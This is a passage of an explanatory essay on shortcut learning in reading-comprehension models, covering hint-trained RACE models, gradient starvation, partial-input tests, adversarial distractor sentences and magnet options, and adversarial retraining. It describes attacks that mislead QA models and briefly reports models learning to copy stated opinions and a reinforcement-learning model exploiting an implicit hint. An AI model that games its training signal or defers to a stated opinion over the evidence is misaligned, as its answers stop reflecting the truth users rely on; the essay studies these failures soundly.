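Parikh and colleagues describe training models on each of the easy versions but give scores only for P9. Scores for some of the others would have been more informative. In O2, for instance, the wrong options come from unrelated questions, so the task is easy but nothing in the passage gives the answer away. If models trained on O2 had also fallen to near chance on the real exam, the problem would extend beyond stated answers to easy training in general. Parikh and colleagues also don't report how the P9-trained models did on other easy versions. Testing them on P3, which also puts the answer in the last sentence but without the words "The answer to", could have shown how closely they depended on the exact form of the hint.

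They also report one score per model, from a single training run. Training starts from random numbers, so a second run would give a somewhat different score, and the standard errors above do not include this variation. For a rough idea of its size, Berzak and colleagues got 42.8% when they retrained the Stanford Attention Reader on RACE, compared with the original 43.3%. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) reports 42.7% for its own Gated Attention Reader, compared with the original 44.1%. Some of these differences may come from how each team built its model.

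Hint-trained models could vary more than this from run to run. Their training doesn't reward doing well without a hint, so two networks equally good at using hints might behave differently on ordinary passages. The average of 28.3% is therefore more reliable than any of the five individual scores, and the Stanford Attention Reader's 2-point lead over chance might shrink or grow considerably in another run.

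Finally, the experiment included no human learners. Parikh and colleagues expect a person who gets a P9 passage to read the first sentence, skip to the end and pick the answer, so students who prepared for the exam using only such passages would also get hardly any practice in reading. They would probably still score well above 28% on the real exam, but they could already read before they started, whereas the models began with little more than a table of word vectors.

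## Why a model trained on stated answers learns to copy them

The hint-trained models scored close to chance on the original exam, even though their training passages still contained the full exam text. They could have learned to use that text as well, but gradient descent changes a model in proportion to the remaining error, and a model that copies the stated answer soon has almost no error left.

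### How a hint uses up the error

A model with only two features is enough to show the effect. It has to choose between two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The hint $x_h$ always equals the label. The comprehension cue $x_c$ equals the label in 70% of examples and is its opposite in the rest. The model weighs the two features and turns the result into a probability:

$$f = w_h x_h + w_c x_c, \qquad P(y) = \sigma(yf), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

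The product $m = yf$ is the margin. It is positive when the model favors the right label, and it grows as the model becomes more confident. The loss on an example is $-\log \sigma(m)$, so the example pushes the cue's weight by an amount proportional to

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = \sigma(-m)\, y x_c$$

The factor $y x_c$ is $+1$ when the cue is right and $-1$ when it is wrong, so it averages $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. With both weights at zero, this probability is 0.5, so the average push on the cue's weight is 0.2. Once the hint alone gives a margin of 4, $\sigma(-m)$ has fallen to 0.018, about 28 times smaller. The cue is as informative as it was at the start, but using it would now reduce the model's loss very little.

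| Margin from the hint | Probability of the right label | Average push on the cue's weight | Steps needed to reach this margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.048 | about 80 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.0072 | about 580 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.00013 | about 30,000 |

The last column assumes a step size of 0.1 and a model that learns only from the hint. Longer training helps little because each question's push on the score of its right option keeps shrinking. The arithmetic is similar with four options. The push is proportional to the probability the model gives the wrong options, which is 0.75 if it spreads its probability evenly and 0.02 if it gives the right option 0.98.

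*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it with a network that had to separate two groups of points on a plane. The network ignored vertical position when a narrow gap let it tell the groups apart by horizontal position alone, and neither longer training nor several standard methods against overfitting changed this. After a slight shift of the points closed the gap, the network used both positions.

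A model can rely on a shortcut even when a more reliable feature is available. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a simple classification task in which one feature predicted the label perfectly and another, the shortcut, usually predicted it. The shortcut feature had larger values and therefore larger gradients. The trained model used the shortcut wherever it worked, memorized the remaining training examples, and did worse than guessing on new data.

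### Why comprehension comes too late

However, the two-feature model does not reproduce the collapse to near chance. Its comprehension cue is available from the first step, so the cue's weight grows alongside the hint's. When the hint's weight reaches 4, the cue's weight is about 0.43, half of the 0.85 it would reach without the hint. If the hint then disappears, the model still gets 70% of the answers right, because any positive weight on the cue is enough for that accuracy.

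The five models had to learn real comprehension almost entirely from the exam questions, because no ready-made number represents it. If that takes longer than learning to copy, copying will have removed most of the error before the models have a useful comprehension feature for training to strengthen.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyzed a small network in this position. Each input is a list of numbers that are either $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither is useful alone and the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

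In their proof, the weights on the shortcut grow exponentially from early in training. The weights for the real rule can also grow exponentially but have a much smaller head start. Once the shortcut produces large margins, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ also suppresses their growth, as in the two-feature model. The network ends up right on nearly all examples where the shortcut holds and wrong on nearly all where it fails, even with about as much data as it would need to learn the real rule if there were no shortcut.

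The proof applies when counterexamples are very rare. In simulations with more of them, the network did eventually learn the real rule, although it also kept the shortcut. Counterexamples help because a model that relies confidently on the shortcut has a large loss on each of them. For a simplified network with a single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated how fast the real rule grows once the shortcut is in place:

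$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are counterexamples and 0.014 when 0.1% are, and it approaches zero as they disappear. The hint version is the extreme case because it has no counterexamples. Every training passage states the correct answer, so training never penalizes a model for copying it.

The design of the five models probably also makes copying quick to learn. The answer comes at the end of the passage, where the backward recurrent network starts. The forward network reaches the answer just after a copy of the question, so the answer's vectors can carry traces of the question, and attention gives more weight to vectors that match the question. The model then only has to learn that an option matches when it has the same words. Parikh and colleagues did not report how the scores changed during training, so this account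 rests on the architecture and on experiments with other shortcuts.

### What happens when some questions need more

Lai and colleagues followed this process in reading-comprehension models in their 2021 study of paired SQuAD questions. Their F1 scores combine two measures. Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model included, and

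$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the correct answer is "September 1876" and the model marks "in September 1876", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, usually reported as 80.

To make questions that required recognizing a paraphrase, the researchers machine-translated each question into German, then Chinese, then back into English. They kept a question only if it shared at most a quarter of its content words with the sentence containing the answer. The easier version had the same question, but its passage left out the sentences with competing answers.

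One question was "When did Luther graduate?" The full passage said that he entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. After training on only the harder questions, BiDAF matched "graduate" with receiving the degree and answered 1506. When more than 70% of its training questions had a shortcut, it still picked out dates as possible answers but no longer matched the paraphrase.

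BiDAF learned the shortcut first, whether shortcut questions were common or rare. With 90% shortcut questions, its F1 on them rose quickly in the first 300 steps, then stayed at about 85 for the next 800 while its F1 on the harder questions hardly moved. With only 10% shortcut questions, the gap between the two scores peaked at 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as the score on the harder questions rose above 60.

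Lai and colleagues also measured how much training each kind of question took. They used BERT, a larger network pretrained on general text, and trained separate copies on the two versions. BERT reached an F1 of 90 on its training questions after 250 steps with the shortcut available and after 350 steps without it. They then limited how many hidden units (the numbers that a layer passes on) in its last layer could contribute to the answer. With the shortcut, 96 units were enough for an F1 of 91, while BERT needed 384 without it.

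The shorter passages in the shortcut version could explain part of this difference, because they leave fewer places to look. But the researchers found the same pattern in a second set of questions, where they created the shortcut by adding a sentence that closely matched the question. Those passages were longer, so length alone cannot explain why shortcuts were easier to learn.

When 90% of its training questions had shortcuts, BiDAF still kept most of its F1 on the harder questions, because it could reduce its error on the remaining 10% by recognizing paraphrases. In the hint version, every training question has a shortcut.

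### Which shortcut a model learns

A hinted passage allows more than one shortcut. A model could look at the last few words, look for the phrase "The answer to", or choose the option that shares the most words with the passage. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained pretrained BERT and RoBERTa models on questions that several shortcuts could answer equally well, then tested them on questions where only one of those shortcuts still worked.

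When the models had to mark an answer in the passage, they learned to look in the first sentence more readily than they learned to look for the sentence most similar to the question or for a name of the right type. On RACE, Shinoda and colleagues compared two shortcuts: choosing the option with the greatest word overlap, and choosing an option with a particular word that is unusually common in correct answers. The models relied on overlap early in training, but by the end they relied more on the particular word. The researchers suggest that these networks may already be equipped to detect repeated words, while learning which word goes with correct answers takes hundreds of steps.

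They also measured how easy each shortcut was to learn, using description length. This is the number of bits needed to communicate all the correct answers to someone who has the questions and can train the same model. The model first trains on a small portion of the data and predicts the answers in the next portion, then trains again from its starting point on everything up to there, and so on:

$$\text{description length} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{1}{P_n}$$

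Here $N$ is the number of questions, and $P_n$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer to question $n$ after training only on the portions before the one containing that question. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the total, and an even guess among four options adds 2 bits. A model that learns a rule from the first few questions therefore has a small total.

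Each RACE set had 3,000 questions, so guessing every answer would take 6,000 bits. When the particular word was the only working shortcut, BERT needed about 520 bits and RoBERTa 410. When word overlap was the only one, they needed 4,160 and 3,550. Even a rule that is easy to state, such as choosing the option with the most words in common, can be hard for a model to learn from examples. The hint version of the full RACE training set would provide far more examples, and an answer stated at a fixed place is a stronger signal than ordinary overlap.

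Shinoda and colleagues then varied the share of counterexamples, training questions on which a shortcut fails, to find the share at which BERT scored equally well whether or not the shortcut worked. On SQuAD, this took 70% counterexamples for the first-sentence shortcut. On RACE, it took 80% for the particular word and 90% for word overlap. The easier shortcuts needed fewer counterexamples, whereas Shinoda and colleagues report that earlier work on simple grammar tasks found the opposite.

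However, equal scores may be too strict a test. Questions with a lot of word overlap could be easier even for a model that reads well, so a gap between the two groups does not prove that the model still uses the shortcut. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary questions the hint-trained models would have needed to preserve their ability. Lai and colleagues' results suggest that even 10% could preserve a good deal of it.

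### Planting an answer and then breaking the link

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the hint version. Its experiments planted a signal that agreed with the answer throughout training, then broke the link at test time. The models were small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with about 10.7 million adjustable numbers and no pretraining. They learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions step by step, keeping only the last digit of each result.

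In one experiment, an early part of the calculation produced a digit $z$. The network then had to square $z$ twice and add another number. During training, the researchers chose that number so that the final answer was always $z$. If $z$ was 3, for example, squaring it twice gave 81, which counts as 1, and the added number was 2. The network could do the addition or copy the 3 from earlier in its working. At test time, the researchers changed the added number. With 5 instead of 2, the correct answer was 6, but copying still gave 3.

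The network scored 100% on new expressions built like the training ones and 7.0% after the change. In 92.7% of the changed cases, it answered with the digit it could have copied. The training data included correct additions, since two of the three functions that could produce $z$ add digits at every step. Training on an operation evidently did not ensure that the network would use it where copying also worked.

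Yang and colleagues trained a second network of nearly the same design that could use only the current part of the calculation, which hid the earlier digit. It scored 87.3% on the changed expressions, so the task could be learned from the same training expressions when the shortcut was hidden. In five more experiments with other planted signals, the network with full access scored between 0.3% and 14.7% after the link between signal and answer broke, while the restricted network scored between 86.0% and 99.7%.

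The hint-trained reading models faced an easier test. The ordinary exam contains no false hints, so a model that looks for a stated answer finds nothing useful and scores near chance. If Parikh and colleagues had put a wrong option in the final sentence, a model that copied it would have scored close to zero.

Other small transformers, also without pretraining, did stop relying on a copying rule. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained them on lists of statements that assigned values to items and sometimes updated those values. The network had to give the current value of one item. Copying from a fixed distance before the end worked only when that item's last update was there. Where three distances were possible, this rule was right a third of the time, and networks stayed near that score for thousands of steps before learning to look up the item. All 75 networks in the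 main experiment ended with at least 99.9% accuracy. Because the rule got two thirds of the answers wrong, it left plenty of error to drive further learning, whereas copying from the hint version leaves almost none.

Liao and Liang also designed their training documents so that two rules always gave the same answer, because the current value was both the most recent and the least frequent. They then edited test documents to see which rule a network followed. In one setting, networks that differed only in their random seed moved toward the rarer value in 10%, 48% and 98% of documents. When two rules always agree in training, the loss does not favor either one, and chance can make a large difference to which one the network learns. Hint training likewise does not distinguish a model that only copies from one that copies and can also read. Each of the five hint-trained scores comes from a single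 run, so this is another reason to be cautious about them.

Pretrained models can also learn to copy stated answers. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a math problem was correct, and the input ended with someone's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct." The opinion was usually right in training and usually wrong at test time.

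The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The fine-tuned models averaged 0.062, so they nearly always ranked the incorrect solution higher. They had already scored 0.113 before fine-tuning, so most of their tendency to go along with the stated opinion was there from the start, even though the result looks like the hint experiment repeated in modern models.

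*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes a related failure in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers. The training tasks contained an implicit hint, and the model learned to exploit it, which weakened its reasoning.

Matton and colleagues' other task is better evidence that fine-tuning can create the problem. The models had to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies. In the training data, 95% of the people in one occupation were of one gender, compared with 5% in the other occupation. The test data reversed these proportions. The average AUROC on the reversed test was 0.762 before fine-tuning and 0.271 after. Fine-tuning the same models on biographies with no link between gender and occupation gave 0.938.

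## What models learn from ordinary reading-comprehension data

The habits of exam writers and crowdworkers can accidentally leave shortcuts in ordinary training data, even though no one has pasted answers into it. Before attributing a model's score to comprehension, researchers have to find out how much of that score the model could have achieved without understanding the text.

### Removing the passage or the question

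A partial-input test measures how well a model does with part of the input missing. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, made partial-input versions of five reading tests. They removed the question in some versions by pairing each passage with a randomly chosen question, and removed the passage in others by replacing it with gibberish that still contained the possible answers.

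| Test | Complete input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The first three rows give the accuracy of the Gated Attention Reader, one of the five models that Parikh and colleagues later used. The last row is for QANet, one of the best SQuAD models of 2018.

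Each item in the Children's Book Test has twenty sentences from a story, a twenty-first with a word missing, and ten candidates for that word. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, but when the missing word was a name, the Gated Attention Reader found it half the time without the first twenty sentences. A simpler network did slightly better without those sentences than with them when the missing word was a verb (55.7% against 52.5%) or a preposition (56.9% against 55.2%).

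Some of this reflects knowledge of English rather than a quirk of the data. English speakers can often supply a missing preposition from the sentence alone. A model's success at this is still no evidence that it used the story. Knowledge of English is a weaker explanation for the results on bAbI, a set of computer-generated stories with a vocabulary of 150 words. On one of its twenty tasks, a network scored 91% from the question alone and 93% when it also had the story. On another, it scored 100% without the right question.

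SQuAD and CNN are much better tests of reading comprehension. The CNN test replaces names with codes, so a model cannot use what it has learned about particular people. SQuAD requires a model to select its answer from the passage.

A year later, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) covered RACE, which was not among the five tests, in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?* They fine-tuned the large version of BERT, with 340 million parameters, on RACE questions with parts missing or the words in random order. The last two columns of the table show how much of its above-chance accuracy the model kept, as a share.

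| Training questions | Middle school | High school | Share kept, middle | Share kept, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75.6% | 64.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Passage words shuffled | 63.2% | 56.6% | 75% | 80% |
| No question | 57.7% | 57.8% | 65% | 83% |
| No passage | 48.1% | 51.5% | 46% | 67% |
| Neither | 41.9% | 45.3% | 33% | 51% |
| (Guessing) | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

BERT evidently learned a lot from the options alone. Their length explains little of this, because always picking the longest option scores only 29%.

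Si and colleagues concluded that BERT mainly learns which keywords go with right answers and can solve the task without correct word order. Their design does not quite support the second claim. They altered only the training data, so the model trained on shuffled passages was tested on normal ones. BERT had already learned a good deal about word order in pretraining and could have used that knowledge on the test. The experiment therefore shows only that fine-tuning on RACE hardly needs to teach word order. Similarly, the "no passage" scores come from a model that was trained without passages but tested with them.

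Liusie and colleagues trained and tested ELECTRA models on RACE++ with the passages removed. These models scored 57.3%, compared with 85.0% for models given the passages, so they achieved 54% of the above-chance accuracy without the passages. Similar systems scored 59.1% without passages in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) and 59.4% in *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023).

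Training a model normally and altering only the test is another method, and it shows more directly what the trained model relies on. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) applies it to BERT models on five datasets in which the answers appear in the passage. Shuffling the sentences of each SQuAD passage lowered F1 only from 75.6 to 70.5. The small drop is unsurprising because the sentence with the answer was still intact, and a person could usually have found it too. On TriviaQA, where passages average over 700 words, shuffling lowered F1 from 58.7 to 38.7.

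Sen and Saffari tested BERT on a dataset of real Google searches, where it scored 73.5 with the whole question and 50.3 with only the first word. They also wrote a program that returned the first person in the passage if the question began with "who", the first date if it began with "when", and so on. On four of the five datasets they tested, this program reached over 40% of BERT's score.

### Whether a model that can guess also reads

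A model that can answer questions without the passage may still use the passage when it has one. ELECTRA's 57% score without passages therefore doesn't measure how much of its 85% score with passages came from guessing.

The difference between the two scores does set a minimum. Adding the passage must have turned at least 27.7% of the questions from wrong to right, or the total could not have risen that far. To see what happened on individual questions, Liusie and colleagues took the probabilities $P(y)$ that a model gave to the options and computed an effective number of options:

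$$N = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

$N$ is 4 when the model spreads its probability evenly over four options and 1 when it is certain. One question asks for the name of Mina's sister, with the options Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. A model that ruled out David without reading the passage and gave the other three equal probability would have an $N$ of 3. The drop in $H$ when the model gets the passage measures how much the passage reduces the model's uncertainty.

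Three graduate students then answered some of the questions. Without passages, they correctly answered 92% of the 100 questions on which the passage-free model was most certain, and 32% of the 100 on which it was least certain. On the 50 questions where the passage had removed the most uncertainty, reading it raised the students' accuracy by about 70 points and the model's by 68. On the 50 where it had removed the least, reading it raised the students' accuracy by 22 or 25 points (the paper gives both figures) and the model's by 3.

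The model therefore used the passage when the question required it. When it could guess the answer without the passage, its score cannot show whether it read the passage. The students' results also suggest that much of the model's guessing was sensible, since educated people could also answer most of those questions without the passage.

The Cambridge comparison, which covers English exams at four levels from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (close to a native speaker), is less favorable to the model. Without passages, the model scored between 48.6% and 51.4% at every level. With them, it scored 90.4% at B1, 73.4% at B2, 56.9% at C1 and 64.1% at C2. The passages raised its score by 40 points on the easiest exam but by less than 6 on the C1 exam. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* interprets this as a good sign for the exams, because their difficulty seems to come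 from the reading rather than the guessing. However, the model also got very little out of the harder texts.

### People without the passages

Test designers had encountered this problem decades earlier. In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues gave 197 college students reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. The researchers concluded that scores on the reading task depend substantially on factors other than understanding the passages.

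*Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* (Powers and Wilson, 1993) repeated the exercise, giving students questions for a revised SAT without the passages and asking how they had chosen their answers. According to Education Week (1994), the 350 students beat chance but did worse than 10,000 others who had taken the test with its passages, by up to 21 percentage points on some questions. That is a small gap for a reading test, but Powers and Wilson had picked verbally able students, so the passages probably helped more than the gap suggests.

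The students' most common strategies were to look for answers consistent with the other questions and to infer the missing passage's theme from the whole set of questions. These strategies were also the most likely to succeed, and they require a fair amount of comprehension. The RACE models process each question separately, so they could not have used them.

Researchers disagreed about what such results meant for the SAT. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, reanalyzed the critical studies and examined how questions about the same passage give clues to each other's answers. Katz and colleagues had defended their conclusion in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, citing the high correlation between scores with and without passages. A later study, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, judged more than 60% of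 the items on the revised test to be flawed. The dispute was about the test, and nobody inferred that the students couldn't read.

If a model scores high without seeing the passage, the test is a poor measure of reading, and a high score with the passage is weaker evidence of reading than it looks, but this does not show that the model fails to read.

People and models guess differently, though. Berzak and colleagues compared them on their own set of questions. People and a strong model spread their errors over the wrong options in similar ways when they had the passage, but their guesses followed fundamentally different patterns when they didn't. Zyrianova and colleagues cite the same study for the finding that machines can guess the answers to 47% of RACE questions without the passage. Some of that success probably comes from regularities in the options that a person would not notice.

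### Newer models without the passage

All of these scores come from models fine-tuned on one kind of exam. Today's language models mostly answer without such fine-tuning, so they have had less opportunity to learn the habits of a particular group of question writers. They may instead benefit from having already learned the answers during training.

How often a model can answer without the passage depends on the questions. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), four OLMo models with 7 to 13 billion parameters got 2 to 6% of SQuAD questions right without the passage. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they got 36 to 61%, but random guessing would get about 50%. They also got over half of SQuAD 2.0 right, but about half of the questions in that version have no answer in the passage, so a model can get those right simply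 by replying "unanswerable".

*No Mean Feat* (2025), a study of ways to compress passages, also compares models of different sizes. Qwen3-8B scored 86.5 with the text and 20.3 without it, while the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 81.6 and 7.9. The larger model had more prior knowledge, but both models needed the text for most of their score.

Prior knowledge is almost no help in answering questions about recent events. In *OKBench* (2025), a program writes questions from fresh news articles. The people who checked these questions guessed 10% of the answers correctly before reading the articles and got all of them right afterwards. Given the article, language models with more than about 3 to 4 billion parameters came close to a perfect score. They could not have done that from memory or general knowledge, so they were clearly getting the answers from the articles. But they may have done so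 by fairly simple means, such as finding the sentence that most resembles the question.

### Sentences that mislead

SQuAD did well in the partial-input tests, but models trained on it rely heavily on how much a sentence resembles an answer. Jia and Liang showed this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* by adding to the end of each passage a sentence that looked like an answer to the question but wasn't.

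Jia and Liang give the example of a passage about Super Bowl quarterbacks, which mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question was which quarterback was 38 in that game. A combination of several BiDAF models correctly answered "John Elway". After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, the combined model changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

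A program produced most of these sentences. It replaced names and numbers in the question with similar ones and other words with their opposites, then invented an answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and discarded any sentence that answered the original question. That left up to five sentences per question, and the test used the one that lowered the model's score most.

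Adding a sentence to each passage lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. The Mnemonic Reader held up best, falling from 78.5 to 46.6, while a single BiDAF model fell from 75.5 to 34.3. When a model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it took the wrong one from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

Scoring each model on whichever of several added sentences hurt it most exaggerates the effect. With one added sentence picked at random, the sixteen models averaged 46.6, a loss of more than a third of their original score. People were barely affected, scoring 92.6 on the original passages and 89.2 with a random added sentence.

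A harsher version of the test added ten words of gibberish, chosen by trying many combinations on the model itself. This cut the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 6.7. But gibberish chosen for one model did much less harm to the others. Words that lowered a single BiDAF model's F1 to 4.8 left another type of model at about 58. Such results reflect how hard the researchers searched more than how the models normally behave.

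These failures show that the models were using the passage, because a model that ignored it could not have been misled by the added sentence. But the models gave too much weight to words shared with the question and too little to whether the sentence was about the right person or game. This hardly matters in ordinary SQuAD passages, where the sentence most like the question usually contains the answer.

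Models can also make the opposite mistake and keep their answer when the question changes. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, used a passage in which the Spanish capture Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability when asked what Fort Caroline became, and with 99% when asked what Robert Oppenheimer became. By trying different names, the researchers found at least one such change for more than half of the questions. In a sample of 100 of these changes, 84 made the original answer wrong. The model had been trained to recognize unanswerable questions, which are included in its training data, SQuAD 2.0.

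### Keywords and magnets in RACE

Si and colleagues tried a similar attack on RACE. They joined the question and its wrong options, shuffled the words and put the result at the end of the passage. BERT's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 41.0% on the middle-school questions and from 64.7% to 34.5% on the high-school ones.

In another version, each wrong option was a scrambled sentence from the passage. For a question about why Jenny stays at home, the right option was that she doesn't have a job, and the wrong ones were strings such as "is tired often . day a 's work after He very". A person should find these questions trivial, but BERT got only 43.3% of the high-school ones right.

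Keyword matching is a plausible explanation, since the scrambled options share more words with the passage than the real ones do, but BERT had never trained on ungrammatical options. Welbl and colleagues point out that it is unclear how a model of natural language should handle unnatural text. The researchers also did not test people on the scrambled versions.

Lin, Zou and Ding (2021), in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, avoided the problem by using 8,372 real options from other RACE questions. They tried each one on 346 questions and counted how often a model preferred it to all four of the question's own options. Some were "magnets", which the models preferred almost regardless of the question.

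The wrong options that attracted models most were ones like "A, B and C". Replacing one wrong option with this lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 84.6% to 29.7% and BERT-large's from 68.1% to 16.7%. Exam-wise students also favor such options, so the models may have learned a real habit of examiners. It is harder to justify picking "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie" for a passage on another subject. That option lowered BERT-large's accuracy to 52.4%, though RoBERTa-large still scored 79.8%. Twenty people answered 90% of ordinary questions correctly and 94% of those with one of these added options.

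Magnets may also help explain why Parikh and colleagues' models did no better when the wrong options came from unrelated questions. Irrelevant options are easy to reject only by checking whether they fit the question. If a model partly judges options by how much they sound like right answers, an option from another exam can sound just as right as one from the same exam.

### What retraining repaired

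If a shortcut rarely produces wrong answers on ordinary data, adding training examples on which it fails should make models rely on it less. In the first attempt at this, Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on data that included passages with a misleading sentence at the end, and its F1 on such passages rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the misleading sentence to the start and used different false answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid a few names that had appeared as false answers in training.

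Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, traced the failure to training examples that were too similar. They inserted the misleading sentences at random places and drew the false answers from all the answers in SQuAD. The table gives F1 scores for an improved version of BiDAF. Altered passages made up 20% of the data in the second and third rows.

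| Training data | Ordinary passages | Misleading sentence at the end | At the start, with new false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| With misleading sentences at the end | 83.8 | 79.6 | 46.9 |
| With varied misleading sentences | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.1 |

Varied training restored most of the lost performance on misleading passages but lowered the score on ordinary passages by about one point. Giving the model information about which words were synonyms or opposites recovered nearly all of that point. In about a third of the remaining errors on misleading passages, the model chose its answer from the added sentence. Most of the other errors were on questions that it also got wrong without that sentence.

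The test sentences still came from the same kind of program as the training sentences, so the model might have learned to recognize that program's style. Welbl and colleagues' results are more reassuring. They retrained BERT to detect when a question had changed, and it also made fewer errors when given Jia and Liang's misleading sentences, which are a different kind of test.

Retraining also worked on RACE. Lin and colleagues added a fifth, irrelevant option to every training question, drawn from the 400 strongest magnets. The smaller version of BERT then scored 57.6% when "A, B and C" was among the options, up from 9.4%, and 600 magnets not used in the retraining also misled it much less often. When the irrelevant option about the movie replaced a wrong one, the retrained model scored 67.0%, compared with 60.1% on the original questions. A reader should likewise do better when one of the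 wrong options becomes absurd.

### Edits that nobody designed as a test

Most passages that people want a model to read contain nothing designed to mislead it. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) studied changes that occur naturally. Many reading tests take their passages from Wikipedia, where editors keep revising them. The researchers replaced passages with other versions from the articles' edit histories and kept a question only if its answer still appeared in the text. They tested forty-two models on nine sets of questions.

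On the two SQuAD sets, the performance of BERT and related models fell only slightly. The largest overall drop in F1 was 1.5% of the original score. Some edits, including a few acts of vandalism, improved performance.

The researchers collected questions that these models had failed after an edit and gave them to newer language models. On the 234 questions from the first SQuAD set, GPT-4o fell from 93.2% to 85.9% and Llama 3.1 8B from 87.6% to 73.9%. These drops are larger, but the questions were selected because the edits had already caused other models to fail. Annotators also checked 210 edited passages that had caused failures and found that people could still get the right answer from only 86% of them, so flaws in the passages may explain some of the remaining drop.

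Seven other sets of questions gave mixed results. Thirteen language models lost an average of 3.9% of their score on BoolQ, 4.7% on HotpotQA and 22.2% on DROP, whose questions require counting and arithmetic. Wu and colleagues call the impact broad and severe. The DROP figure is somewhat doubtful, because an edit can change a number needed for the calculation while leaving the old answer in the text, and the annotators checked only SQuAD passages.

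The small losses on SQuAD count against the idea that these models depend on the exact wording of a passage, but they are much weaker evidence of comprehension. An editor who tidies a paragraph usually leaves most of its words in place, so a model that looked for the sentence sharing the most words with the question would be unaffected by most edits. The failures are consistent with this, since the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of cases where the models kept their right answer, compared with 34.5% where they lost it.

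## Whether a near-chance score shows a lack of understanding

Shortcuts make high scores hard to trust. Parikh and colleagues drew their main conclusion from low ones. Laid out in steps, their argument is:

1. Models trained on the hint version answer nearly all questions of that kind.
2. The same models score close to chance on the original exam.
3. A reader who understood the passages would do well on both.
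4. Therefore these models learned patterns in their training data and do not understand language.
5. Therefore they are capable of nothing else.

The scores support the first two statements, except that they are a few points above chance. The claim about readers is reasonable for anyone who already knows English. Together, these claims imply that the five hint-trained networks have little or no usable understanding of exam passages. The last step is the problem, because it infers what networks of this kind can do from what five trained networks did.

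In their introduction, Parikh and colleagues write that the models "do not learn any meaningful comprehension skills", which is a claim about the outcome of training. Later, with their results, they make a claim about what the models are capable of. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) distinguish the two in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of tests like these. They use "architecture" for the design of a network and "model" for a network of that design after training on particular data. A test without its own training set shows what a model learned from the data it trained on. To find out what an architecture can learn, researchers also have to train it on suitable examples of the ability being tested.

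### What the training data have to determine

Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that failing a test should count against a model only if the training data contain enough information to work out the rule. Otherwise, a learner could pass only by luck or by already favoring the right rule.

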